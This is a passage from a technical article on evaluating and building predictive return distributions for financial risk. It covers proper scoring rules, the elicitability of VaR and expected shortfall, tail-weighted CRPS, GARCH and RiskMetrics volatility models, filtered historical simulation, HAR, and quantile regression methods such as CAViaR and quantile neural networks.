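At an outcome of 4, the wide forecast scores better than the narrow one under both rules. Its log score is 5.3 lower, because it gave that outcome about 200 times the density, but its CRPS is only 0.53 lower. As the outcome moves further out, the gap in log score grows with the square of the distance, while the gap in CRPS never exceeds about 0.56.

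On a quiet day with an outcome of 0, the narrow forecast gains an advantage of 0.69 in log score and 0.23 in CRPS. It needs eight such days to make up for one outcome of 4 under the log score, and three under the CRPS. A risk manager who cares about rare bad days therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, but with fat-tailed returns a few days can then decide the whole comparison. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the log score's penalties as harsh, since the score ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to the outcome.

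### Which features have a loss of their own

Forecasters often report only one feature of the distribution, and the loss must then match that feature. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew the process and always gave the correct conditional mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won clearly under squared error, but the pessimist came out slightly ahead under absolute error, with a mean of 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist won under relative error (the miss divided by the forecast). Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which in this skewed process was less than half the mean, so the statistician's forecasts were too high for that loss.

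A feature of a distribution is elicitable if there is a loss function whose expected value is minimised only by the correct value of that feature. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and quantiles are elicitable through the pinball loss. Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile, so it is elicitable, but Gneiting proved that expected shortfall (ES) is not.

A necessary condition, which he credits to Osband, shows why. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable feature, any mixture of them must share it too. Suppose position A loses 10 for certain, while position B loses 20 with probability 2.5% and otherwise nothing. At the 5% level both have an ES of 10, because the worst 5% of cases for B are half losses of 20 and half losses of zero. Now let a coin toss decide which position the bank holds. The loss is 20 with probability 1.25% and 10 with probability 50%, so the worst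 5% of cases average

$$\frac{1.25 \times 20 + 3.75 \times 10}{5} = 12.5 .$$

If ES had its own loss function, a report of 10 would minimise the expected loss for A and for B, and so also for the coin toss, whose expected loss is the average of the two. But the correct ES for the coin toss is 12.5, so no such function exists. The variance has no such function either, for the same reason. A price certain to be 99 and a price certain to be 101 both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 1.

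A and B have different VaRs, though: 10 for A and 0 for B. A loss that looks at VaR and ES together can therefore treat them differently. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions, against a conjecture that such cases were generally impossible, and they gave the general form of the losses. One member of the family is easy to read. Let $q$ be the forecast $\alpha$-quantile of the return and $e$ the forecast average return in the worst $\alpha$ of cases, so that both are negative and VaR and ES are $-q$ and $-e$. The loss is

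$$S(q,e,y) = \frac{q}{e} + \log(-e) - 1 - \frac{\mathbf 1\{y \le q\}(q-y)}{\alpha e}.$$

The expected score is $M(q)/e + \log(-e) - 1$, where $M(q) = q - E[\max(q-Y,0)]/\alpha$. Since $e$ is negative, the expected score is lowest when $M(q)$ is largest, which happens when $q$ is the true quantile. $M(q)$ then equals the true tail average, and the expected score is minimized when $e$ also equals that average.

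With $\alpha$ = 5%, $q$ = −2 and $e$ = −3, every day with a return above −2 has a loss of 0.77, while a day with a return of −5 has a loss of 20.77. A year has about a dozen days below a correct 5% quantile, and half as many at the 2.5% level that bank rules use for ES, so a comparison over one year depends on very few observations. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) lists joint scoring among the tools for comparing tail-risk forecasts, next to the pinball loss for quantiles. Forecasters who publish the whole distribution can avoid the problem, since the distribution can be scored with a proper rule and anyone can compute its ES.

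### Why proper rules disagree

All strictly proper rules reach their minimum at the true distribution, so given enough data, they all rank a candidate that is exactly right first. But no model of returns is exactly right, and the rules weigh errors differently. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that rankings of imperfect forecasts can differ even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) recounts a related result by Patton that losses for a single feature, such as the mean, are certain to rank two forecasts the same way only if both forecasts are correctly specified and one forecaster's information includes all of the other's.

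Buchweitz and colleagues showed that the log score usually penalizes a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor, while CRPS does the opposite. Suppose returns are normal with variance 1, and two normal forecasts have the right mean but variances of 2 and ½. Relative to the true distribution, the wide forecast's expected log score is worse by 0.097 and the narrow one's by 0.153. In CRPS, the wide forecast is worse by 0.020 and the narrow one by 0.014. The CRPS result holds for any family of distributions that differ only in scale, but the log score result depends on the family.

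This matters for risk limits because a bank that selects models by CRPS would pick the narrow forecast. That forecast puts the 1% VaR at 1.645, which losses exceed on 5% of days, so the bank would have five times the intended number of exceptions (days on which the loss exceeds VaR). The wide forecast puts the 1% VaR at 3.29, which losses exceed on one day in two thousand. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same tendency in Covid-19 forecasts and in a retail sales competition, where forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS.

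Rules also differ in how they weigh a few large errors against many small ones. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares five invented models of a sine curve using a family of scores that, for point forecasts, raises the absolute error to a power $\beta$. One model was off by 0.1 everywhere, and another was exact except on a short stretch, where it was off by 2. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the second model ranked best of the five. With $\beta$ = 2, which is squared error, the first model ranked best and the second fell to fourth.

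Their experiments with TabPFN don't fully support training a model on the score used to evaluate it. Versions given further training on one score did not reliably do best on that score, and the version trained with $\beta$ = 0.5 was among the best at every $\beta$ they tested. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) report in *ScoringBench* that rankings on real leaderboards also change with the score.

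### Scoring only the extreme days

Applying the CRPS or the log score only to days when a crash happened invalidates the comparison between forecasters, even if crashes are the main concern. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation of 10,000 cases and three forecasters. Each outcome was normally distributed around a mean that varied from case to case, with one third of the total variance in the mean and two thirds in the noise. The perfect forecaster knew each mean, the unconditional forecaster always gave the long-run distribution, and the extremist knew each mean but always added 2.5 to it.

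| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores far worse than the other forecasters over all cases but best on the highest 5% of outcomes, and the log score shows the same reversal. Scoring only those outcomes makes the rule improper. Multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome moves the minimum of its expected value from the true density $g(y)$ to one proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. If the weight is one for crashes and zero otherwise, the best report puts all its probability on a crash. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a false alarm carries no penalty because the forecast is evaluated only if the event occurs.

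Lerch and colleagues found that the reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable. Returns are hard to predict, so the reversal is a serious problem in finance. However, analysts can safely select days by the forecast, for example by comparing models only on days when a forecast showed high risk, because the forecast was known before the outcome.

The remedy is to put the weight on the thresholds inside the CRPS and keep every day in the average:

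$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\big(F(z) - \mathbf 1\{y \le z\}\big)^2 dz .$$

This threshold-weighted CRPS is proper, and it restores the correct order in the last column of the table. For large losses, $w(z)$ can be one below some return $r$ and zero above it. We can then compute the score by replacing every value above $r$ with $r$, in both forecast and outcome, and taking the ordinary CRPS. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a study of rain forecasts, describes this method.

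For the same two normal forecasts with spreads 1 and 2, and with $r$ = −2, a return of −4 gives the narrow forecast a penalty of 1.98 and the wide one 1.72. Any return above −2 gives them penalties of about 0.0001 and 0.014. The wide forecast is still penalized on calm days for the probability it gave to large losses, and the outcome-selected score omits this small, regular penalty.

Another version weights the quantile levels in the pinball form. *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression perspective* (2025) gives the left-tail weight as $(1-\tau)^2$, which weights the 5% quantile 361 times as heavily as the 95% quantile.

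Some tail scores are not proper. *DeepLévy* (2026), whose data include Bitcoin returns, reports a tail CRPS that integrates only below the forecast's own 10% quantile and above its own 90% quantile. The paper acknowledges that this score is not strictly proper but defends it by arguing that all methods face the same rule. Under this rule, a forecast that gives a 50% chance to a 90% fall and a 50% chance to a 90% rise can get the best possible score. Its 10% and 90% quantiles are those two extremes, and it puts no probability beyond them, so it scores zero on every day with a smaller move. The models in the comparison presumably did not exploit this, but a score that such an absurd forecast can win is weak evidence of how well a model predicts tails.

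The weighted CRPS with a sharp threshold cannot distinguish two forecasts that agree in the tail and differ elsewhere, so Lerch and colleagues suggest weights that fade out smoothly. Weighting also does not compensate for scarce data. In their tests, the ordinary log score was about as good as the weighted scores, or better, at detecting that a normal forecast beat a fat-tailed one on normal data. In the table, the perfect and unconditional forecasters differ by only 0.001 on the weighted score, although only the perfect forecaster knows the mean of each case.

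## Volatility models, the predictive distributions finance already had

Econometricians had a working recipe for predictive distributions decades before deep learning reached finance. They write tomorrow's return as

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + \sqrt{h_{t+1}}\; z_{t+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $h_{t+1}$ is the variance forecast made today, and $z_{t+1}$ is a random draw with mean zero and variance one. The forecaster first predicts $h$ and then chooses a shape for $z$, such as the normal distribution. The two together determine every quantile of tomorrow's return. Most of the effort goes into $h$, the more predictable part.

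### From a constant variance to GARCH

Traditional econometric models assumed that the variance of the next error never changes. Engle (1982) thought this implausible in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*. Economists who wanted a changing variance usually tied it to an outside variable, which required them to know what caused the changes. Engle's ARCH model needs only the series itself. In its simplest form, the next variance is a constant plus a multiple of today's squared surprise, $\varepsilon_t^2$, where the surprise is the outcome minus its forecast mean. Engle applied the model to British inflation and found that the estimated variances rose substantially in the 1970s.

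The simplest ARCH model forgets a shock after one period, and a longer memory needs more coefficients. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, solved this by adding past variances to the equation. He recalls in *The Story of GARCH* (2022) that he was a second-year doctoral student working for Engle, and that he programmed the first version the day after a visitor, David Hendry, asked whether a more general model was possible. The usual version, GARCH(1,1), is

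$$h_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t^2 + \beta\, h_t .$$

The new forecast is a weighted average of the long-run variance, today's squared surprise and the forecast that the model had made for today. Engle (2001), in *GARCH 101*, gives 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90 as typical weights for daily data. If an index has a long-run variance of 1 in squared percentage points, which means a daily spread of 1%, then $\omega$ = 0.02, $\alpha$ = 0.08 and $\beta$ = 0.90. Suppose the variance forecast for today was 1 and the index falls by 4%. With a mean of zero, the next variance is

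$$h_{t+1} = 0.02 + 0.08 \times 16 + 0.90 \times 1 = 2.2 .$$

The standard deviation rises to √2.2, or 1.48%, and the 1% VaR under a normal distribution rises from 2.33% to 3.45%. If the index doesn't move the next day, the variance only falls to 0.02 + 0.90 × 2.2 = 2.0, so one bad day widens the forecast for weeks.

A 4% rise would have had the same effect, because the equation squares the surprise. Engle finds very convincing evidence that falls in broad share indices raise later volatility more than equal rises do. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues, however, found no consistent pattern of this kind in the Dow stocks. Asymmetric versions such as EGARCH and GJR-GARCH can give falls more weight.

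A GARCH model is a probabilistic regressor with three coefficients, which forecasters choose by minimising the log score. For any trial values, they run the equation through the history to get a variance for each day, then average the daily normal log scores, with $h_t$ as the variance.

The investment bank J.P. Morgan popularised a version with nothing to estimate. In October 1994 it published its internal method, RiskMetrics, along with free volatility and correlation data for about twenty markets. Mina and Xiao (2001), in *Return to RiskMetrics*, reduce the method to two assumptions: returns are normal, and an exponentially weighted moving average of past returns gives the best estimate of volatility. With the usual daily decay factor of 0.94,

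$$h_{t+1} = 0.94\,h_t + 0.06\,r_t^2 .$$

After the same 4% fall, the RiskMetrics variance is 0.94 + 0.96 = 1.90, close to the GARCH figure. The two forecasts diverge at longer horizons. In GARCH, the expected excess over the long-run variance shrinks by 2% a day, since $\alpha + \beta$ = 0.98, and halves in about 34 days. RiskMetrics has no long-run variance to return to, and its forecast for every future day is 1.90.

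| Spread of the total return after the 4% fall | GARCH | RiskMetrics | Constant variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | 1.48% | 1.38% | 1.00% |
| Next 10 days | 4.58% | 4.36% | 3.16% |
| Next 252 days (a year) | 17.7% | 21.9% | 15.9% |

Banks have often converted a one-day VaR to a ten-day one by multiplying it by √10. For the GARCH forecast, this gives a ten-day spread of 4.69% instead of 4.58%, which hardly matters, but scaling by the square root of time over a year gives 23.5% instead of 17.7%.

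### Attaching a shape

With the coefficients above and a normal $z$, the excess kurtosis of the returns is about 1.4, well below the usual range for daily data. Bollerslev (1987), in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, measured how much kurtosis GARCH leaves unexplained in daily exchange rates from 1980 to 1985. The dollar–pound rate had a kurtosis of 4.81, against 3 for a normal distribution, and dividing each surprise by its GARCH spread lowered this only to 4.63.

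He therefore gave $z$ a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. He estimated about eight for the pound, which implies a kurtosis of 4.45. A t distribution with a constant variance also failed his tests, so the model needed both changing variance and heavy tails.

With eight degrees of freedom, the 1% VaR after the 4% fall is 3.72% instead of 3.45%, and the 0.1% VaR is 5.78% instead of 4.58%. Multiplying the raw t quantile by the GARCH spread without rescaling would incorrectly give a 1% VaR of 4.30%, because a raw t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has variance $\nu/(\nu-2)$ rather than one.

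Michańków also uses a skewed t, which stretches one side of the distribution and compresses the other by a factor $\xi$. At $\xi$ = 0.9, the loss side is 11% wider than in the symmetric version, the gain side is 10% narrower, and 55% of the probability lies below the peak. The mean also falls below the peak, and the forecaster has to correct for this shift.

Another option is to take the distribution's shape from the data. Historical simulation, a common method at banks since the 1990s, assumes that tomorrow will repeat some day in the recent past. *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors* (Gurrola-Perez and Murphy, 2015) describes a typical version, which revalues today's portfolio under the market changes of each of the last 1,000 days and reports the tenth-worst result as the 1% VaR. The method makes no assumption about the tail, but its VaR can never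 exceed the worst loss in its window. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) found that the method reacts too little to changes in risk, and that large losses raise the measured risk while large gains do not, even though both are signs of a volatile market.

Barone-Adesi, Bourgoin and Giannopoulos complained in 1998 that most VaR models handled either non-normal returns or changing variance, but not both. Filtered historical simulation handles both by dividing each past return by the spread estimated for its own day, then multiplying the result by today's spread. If the index fell by 1.5% on a quiet day with a spread of 0.5%, it moved three standard deviations, which becomes a fall of 4.45% at today's spread of 1.48%. A 3% fall on a day with a spread of 1.5% becomes one of 2.97%. The smaller original fall therefore gives the worse scenario, and the method can produce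 losses larger than any in the history.

Engle compared several of these methods on a $1 million portfolio of shares and bonds on 23 March 2000, just before technology shares slid. Sorting ten years of returns gave a 1% VaR of $22,477. Sorting only the returns since January gave $35,159, but that window has fewer than 60 days, so the figure is close to its worst loss. GARCH forecast a standard deviation of 1.46%, almost double the ten-year average, which gave a VaR of $33,977 under a normal distribution. The 1% quantile of the rescaled surprises was 2.844 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution, which would raise VaR to about $41,500 (Engle prints $39,996). The portfolio lost $67,000 on 14 April. Over the following year and a quarter, with the variance updated every day, losses exceeded VaR only once, when about three exceptions would be expected.

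In *Backtesting Derivative Portfolios with Filtered Historical Simulation (FHS)* (2002), Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper tested the filtered method on the derivative portfolios of many financial institutions. The method was adequate overall, but its VaR estimates were too high for swaps at long horizons and too low for options and futures at short horizons.

When a volatility model reacts quickly, traders may also have to find cash at short notice. Clearing houses use such models to set margin, the collateral that traders must post, and often require extra margin by the next morning. If margin equals the 1% VaR, the 4% fall in the GARCH example raises the margin on a $100 million position from $2.33 million to $3.45 million, when cash is likely to be scarce. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy consider these cash demands separately when choosing a model, since the model with the best forecast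 for the next day may also lead to the largest margin calls in a crisis.

### Measuring volatility within the day

A day's squared return is a very noisy measure of that day's variance. If $z$ is normal, even a forecaster who knows the true variance every day must have an R² below one third when predicting squared returns, and with the coefficients above the R² would be only about 14%. Many researchers in the 1990s doubted GARCH because its forecasts explained almost none of the variation in daily squared returns. According to Bollerslev, he and Torben Andersen responded in 1998 by measuring each day's variance as the sum of squared returns within the day. Against this less noisy measure, GARCH reached R² values as high as 50%.

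The defence ended up drawing researchers away from GARCH, because a good measure of past volatility is also a good input for forecasting it. Realised volatility is the square root of that sum of squared intraday returns. Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, forecasts it by ordinary regression on its own past:

$$RV_{t+1} = c + \beta_d RV_t^{(d)} + \beta_w RV_t^{(w)} + \beta_m RV_t^{(m)} + \text{error},$$

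where the three inputs are today's realised volatility and its averages over the last week and month. The name HAR, for heterogeneous autoregressive, refers to Corsi's idea that traders with daily, weekly and monthly horizons each contribute to volatility. The model looks back over 22 trading days but estimates only four numbers. Take invented coefficients of 0.05, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. If today's volatility was 2.5%, the week's average 1.5% and the month's 1%, the forecast for tomorrow is 0.05 + 1.00 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 1.75%.

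HAR gives a point forecast of volatility, so a predictive distribution for the return also requires a choice of shape. The shape should have fatter tails than a normal distribution because, although returns divided by their own day's realised volatility are close to normal, the volatility forecast contains errors. A least-squares fit also estimates the mean volatility, which is lower than the standard deviation of the return when volatility is uncertain. If tomorrow's volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, its mean is 1.5%, but the standard deviation of the return is √2.5, or about 1.58%.

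Corsi cites evidence that direct models of realised volatility forecast much better than GARCH. These models need reliable intraday prices, though, and Bollerslev expects GARCH to remain in use where those data don't exist, including for thinly traded assets and in most applications outside finance.

### Where the recipe falls short

GARCH forecasts volatility from past returns and little else. Engle notes that the same estimation method can handle additional predictors, but by 2001 attempts to find the ultimate causes of volatility had had little success. With hundreds of firm characteristics, the modeller has to choose the terms and interactions by hand and make sure that the variance stays positive. A portfolio of 500 shares also has 124,750 pairwise correlations to model. Filtered historical simulation partly avoids modelling them by keeping all the assets' moves from the same day together,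 although filtering each series separately changes the correlations somewhat.

In standard volatility models, only the width of the distribution changes from day to day. Skew and tail heaviness stay fixed. In filtered historical simulation, the set of rescaled surprises also stays fixed, apart from slow changes as the window moves forward. Suppose a drug company's shares will rise or fall 20% tomorrow, depending on a regulator's decision. If the past month was quiet, GARCH forecasts a narrow distribution with a single peak and widens its forecast only after the decision.

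At long horizons, the GARCH forecast returns to its average too quickly. Under the coefficients above, the correlation between squared returns shrinks by 2% with each extra day of lag. Safari and colleagues estimated a slower decay for the size of daily returns, roughly $l^{-0.45}$ at a lag of $l$ days. The two decay rates give similar values at 100 days, but at 250 days the slower one leaves about 8% of the correlation at lag one, against less than 1% for GARCH. Corsi similarly criticizes standard GARCH models because their volatility swings average out over longer periods, while those in real markets persist. HAR keeps more of this persistence, but at horizons well beyond a month it also returns to its average.

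### How they stand as baselines

Despite these weaknesses, the simple models are still hard to beat at forecasting volatility. Researchers have proposed dozens of GARCH variants, but Bollerslev wrote in 2022 that GARCH(1,1) was still surprisingly hard to beat convincingly on new data. GARCH(1,1) has also beaten deep networks at short horizons, and HAR has become a standard benchmark for pretrained models.

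Michańków compared neural networks with GARCH on VaR for four share indices, using 2,487 daily forecasts for each that ended in 2021. The best network came closer to the intended exception rate than the best GARCH model in six of eight cases (four indices at the 1% and 5% levels), mostly by small margins. At the 1% level, the networks' rates ranged from 0.84% to 1.12% and GARCH's from 0.80% to 0.97%. The standard error of such a rate is about 0.2 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. At the 5% level, the best GARCH models for the German and Korean indices had about 6% exceptions, more than two standard errors too many, while the networks had 5.42% for both. Each figure is the best result from several versions of a method tested on the same days, which makes both methods look better than they are. Oddly, three of the four best GARCH results at the 1% level used a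 normal distribution, which usually gives too many exceptions at that level.

*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* tested whether simulated returns for thirty US shares had the same overall distribution as the real ones. GARCH(1,1) passed less often than models in which the market switches between hidden regimes, each with its own distribution. But drawing past returns at random, with no volatility forecast, matched or beat the regime models on this kind of fit, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the next day's returns. A test of the number and timing of VaR exceptions is more relevant to risk limits, and a VaR built from the regime model passed one on data from January 2024 to April 2026. That period has only 572 trading days, in which a correct 1% VaR would have about six exceptions.

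Other researchers replace one part of the two-step method. *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk* (2025) rescales past returns, as filtered historical simulation does, but uses models of the return's quantiles instead of a GARCH variance.

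## Quantile regression

A volatility model arrives at a quantile in two steps, a variance forecast and then a shape. Quantile regression forecasts the quantile directly. Koenker and Bassett introduced it in 1978 by taking linear regression and replacing squared error with the pinball loss. For a chosen level $\alpha$ and features $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the model is

$$q_\alpha(x) = \beta_{0,\alpha} + \beta_{1,\alpha}\,x_1 + \dots + \beta_{p,\alpha}\,x_p ,$$

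and the fitted coefficients are those with the lowest average pinball loss over past cases. The true quantile minimises that loss whatever the distribution, so the modeller never has to choose a shape. Without features, the fit returns the ordinary sample quantile. With them, the line tilts, but about 5% of the training cases still lie below a fitted 5% line.

Around 1760, Ruđer Bošković proposed median regression, which fits a line by minimising absolute error. This was some 45 years before Legendre published least squares, but few people used median regression before computers because the calculation is tedious by hand. Software now solves it as a linear programme.

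Each quantile level has its own coefficients, so a feature can affect the tails without affecting the centre. *Changing Risk-Return Profiles* (Crump, Everaert and colleagues, 2018), a New York Fed staff report, regressed quarterly US stock returns on the previous quarter's realised volatility of financial shares. The 5% line sloped steeply down and the 95% line steeply up, but the slopes for the mean and the median were essentially zero, so an analyst using only least squares would have discarded the feature.

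Suppose the return is $v \times z$, where $v$ is a volatility known in advance and $z$ has a fixed but unknown distribution. The quantile of the return at level $\alpha$ is then $v$ times the quantile of $z$ at that level, so the regression estimates the quantile of $z$ as the slope on $v$. If $z$ followed the fat-tailed t distribution in the first section (excess kurtosis 3), the slopes would be −1.59 at the 5% level and −2.57 at the 1% level.

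A quantile regression fit depends on which side of the fitted line each return falls, and hardly at all on how far away it is, so one crash can't pull the whole line down. If the line is at −2%, moving a return from −5% to −10% changes the loss but not the best coefficients.

### When today's VaR depends on yesterday's

Volatility clusters, so today's quantile is a useful input for tomorrow's. Engle and Manganelli, in *CAViaR*, a 1999 working paper that reached a journal in 2004, made the quantile update itself from day to day. The name stands for conditional autoregressive value at risk. One version is

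$$\mathrm{VaR}_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{VaR}_t + \beta_2\,|r_t| .$$

With invented coefficients of 0.07, 0.90 and 0.20 and a 1% VaR of 2.30% today, a 4% fall in the index raises the next VaR to 0.07 + 2.07 + 0.80 = 2.94%. A day with no movement then lowers it only to 2.72%. Another version gives gains and losses separate coefficients.

The CAViaR equation is closely related to GARCH. If the standard deviation follows $\sigma_{t+1} = a + b\sigma_t + c|r_t|$ and the standardised return has a fixed shape, VaR is a constant multiple of $\sigma$, and multiplying the equation by that constant gives the CAViaR equation. In a standard volatility model of this kind, the 1% and 5% VaR therefore rise and fall in proportion. CAViaR estimates the coefficients separately for each level, so the 1% VaR can react to a shock more sharply than the 5% VaR, or recover more slowly.

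As in GARCH, the recursion gives the model a long memory with few coefficients. *Conditional Quantile Estimation for GARCH Models* notes that Koenker and Zhao's 1996 quantile regression for ARCH models lacked this advantage.

A CAViaR model is harder to estimate than a linear quantile regression because yesterday's VaR isn't observed. Each trial set of coefficients produces a different history of VaRs, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. Engle and Manganelli used a genetic algorithm to search for the coefficients. *CAViaR* (1999) also introduced the Dynamic Quantile test, which checks whether the chance of an exception depends on anything known beforehand.

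### Trees and networks

In a linear model, the analyst has to specify every curve and interaction. Quantile forests, which Meinshausen introduced in 2006, find them automatically. An ordinary random forest sends a new case down many decision trees and averages the past outcomes that landed in the same leaves. To estimate the 5% quantile, a quantile forest instead sorts those outcomes, with their weights, and takes the value at which the cumulative weight reaches 5%. The trees needn't be trained with the pinball loss.

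Boosted trees do use it. Each new tree corrects the forecast of the earlier ones, and each leaf moves its cases by a quantile of their remaining errors. The leaves need to be large, because in a leaf with 20 cases the 1% quantile is little more than the worst of them. Neither kind of tree extrapolates well, so on a day more turbulent than any in the training data, the forecast stays near the worst in that data.

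Neural networks need the least adaptation, since only the loss has to change. Chronopoulos, Raftapostolos and Kapetanios (2023), in *Forecasting Value-at-Risk Using Deep Neural Network Quantile Regression*, did this for the S&P 500. Their networks used the inputs of four standard VaR models (GARCH, RiskMetrics and two versions of CAViaR) but replaced the linear relationship between inputs and VaR with a flexible nonlinear one. They trained the networks once, on 7,053 days from September 1985, and forecast ten days ahead over the 2,000 days to August 2020.

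The reported errors are 50% to 98% below those of linear quantile regression, which is hard to take at face value. The measure is the root mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, which the true quantile doesn't minimise. If returns are normal, a perfect forecast of the 1% quantile has an error of about 2.5 standard deviations, while the mean, which minimises this measure, has an error of 1. No forecast can therefore reduce the error of a correct benchmark by much more than 60%, so the larger gains imply that the linear benchmark was far off or that the measure captures something other than VaR accuracy.

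Their significance tests are better founded because they use the pinball loss. The basic deep network differed from the linear model at the 1% significance level in all twelve comparisons (four sets of inputs, three quantile levels). Another test checks whether a rival forecast adds information to a given one. At the 1% quantile, the networks passed this test in 757 of 799 cases (95%) and the linear models in 173 of 188 (92%). The networks rank first by number of passes, but there were more network variants to test. In 751 of the networks' cases, the test was inconclusive because it could reject neither forecast.

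These tests only compare models with each other, so a VaR model can outperform the others and still have too many exceptions. Detecting that requires a different kind of backtest.

### Quantiles that cross

Two quantile lines with different slopes cross somewhere. Suppose an analyst fits −0.8 − 1.6$v$ for the 1% quantile and −0.1 − 1.8$v$ for the 5% quantile, where $v$ is today's volatility in percent. On an ordinary day with $v$ = 1, the forecasts are −2.4% and −1.9%. At $v$ = 4, they are −7.2% and −7.3%, so the model gives a 5% chance of a return below −7.3% but only a 1% chance of one below −7.2%, which is impossible. Crossing tends to occur in turbulent markets, where the training data are sparse.

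The simplest remedy is to sort the forecasts. Sorting never raises the total pinball loss, because the loss can be written as

$$L_\alpha(q,y) = \max(q-y,0) - \alpha q + \alpha y .$$

Swapping the forecasts of two levels changes the total of the $-\alpha q$ terms but not the totals of the first and last terms. If the forecasts for levels $a < b$ are in the wrong order by a gap $d$, the swap lowers the total loss by $(b-a)d$, whatever the outcome. In the example, the reduction is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. This reduction is certain but small, and the swapped forecasts are still not believable, because the 1% quantile is only a tenth of a point below the 5% quantile.

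Training all quantile levels together in a network with shared hidden layers helps prevent crossed forecasts, because the levels' errors tend to move together more than those of separate models. Baruník, Hronec and Tobek (2025), in *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks*, trained 37 levels jointly and report no crossed forecasts, although their loss doesn't forbid crossing. As a safeguard, their later processing still raises any quantile that is less than 0.01 percentage points above the one below it.

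A network can also guarantee that its quantiles never cross by outputting the lowest quantile and then a series of steps up to the others. It passes each raw step $s$ through $\log(1+e^s)$, which is always positive. With a lowest quantile of −2.5 and raw steps of −1, 0 and 1, the next quantiles are −2.19, −1.49 and −0.18. However, an error in an early step shifts every quantile after it. Quantiles from a quantile forest can't cross either, because every level comes from the same sorted list.

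### From a grid of quantiles to a distribution

A set of quantiles gives a few points on the cumulative distribution, and the forecaster has to fill in the rest. The crudest way is to connect the points with straight lines. If the 5% quantile is −2% and the 25% quantile is −0.6%, the line between them puts the 10% quantile at −1.65%. The resulting density is a step function, constant between adjacent quantiles.

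Baruník and colleagues fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, through their 37 points and differentiate it to get the density. The spline can wiggle, and wherever the cumulative curve falls, the density is negative. Their procedure then uses straight lines instead. This happens mostly for tiny stocks that often don't trade, where much of the probability sits at a return of exactly zero. It also happened for Idenix Pharmaceuticals in October 2014, five days before its delisting, when the forecast was a spike around zero. Merck had made a takeover offer in June.

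Splines don't help beyond the outermost quantiles. Baruník and colleagues put the remaining probability in two lumps at the ends, which barely affects the variance but distorts the kurtosis. For a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose true kurtosis is 9, their method gives 6.4. Correcting for this with formulas estimated on a million simulated distributions raises the figure to 8.3.

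Crump and colleagues estimate only four quantiles, at the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% levels, then choose the skewed t distribution whose quantiles at those levels are closest to these estimates. The skewed t has four parameters, for location, scale, skew and tail heaviness. They think a fine grid of quantiles would need smoothing and restrictions against crossing, whereas the skewed t is already a valid distribution. The method comes from earlier work on economic growth by Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone.

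They tested this on 300 quarters from 1947 to 2021, against a distribution that ignored all predictors. The realised volatility of financial shares improved the average log score by 0.079, so the forecast typically gave the outcome about 8% more density. The same variable did worse than a constant as a point forecaster, with a mean squared error about 3% higher. Eleven of the 15 predictors made the one-quarter distribution worse. The gain from volatility came mainly from narrower forecasts in calm periods and hardly at all from the tails. The method fits no regression below the 5% quantile, so a 1% VaR from it is an extrapolation of the skewed t.

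A model can also assume a shape for the distribution and still use the pinball loss. *Conditional continuous quantile forecasting under rough and heavy-tailed market dynamics* (2026) describes a network that outputs the parameters of a Student's t distribution, so no interpolation between quantiles is necessary. The network trains jointly on the log score and the pinball loss at several quantile levels. On simulated series and one-minute Bitcoin returns, it had better log scores than GARCH-type models, but its quantile accuracy was only competitive.

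### Ten observations in the tail

No choice of loss function adds to the ten or so returns that lie below the 1% quantile in a thousand trading days. For independent draws, the standard error of an estimated quantile is roughly

$$\frac{1}{f(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}} ,$$

where $f(q_\alpha)$ is the density at the quantile. With 1,000 draws from the fat-tailed t distribution above, it is 0.08 standard deviations at the 5% level and 0.20 at the 1% level. This is for a quantile that never moves. A regression has to estimate from the same ten points how the quantile responds to each feature.

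Chronopoulos and colleagues simulated the effect on networks. In one simulation, the predictor was a GARCH series and the true quantile was a wavy function of it. With 1,000 observations, the best network's average squared error was 59% below that of linear quantile regression at the 20% level, but 7% below at the 1% level.

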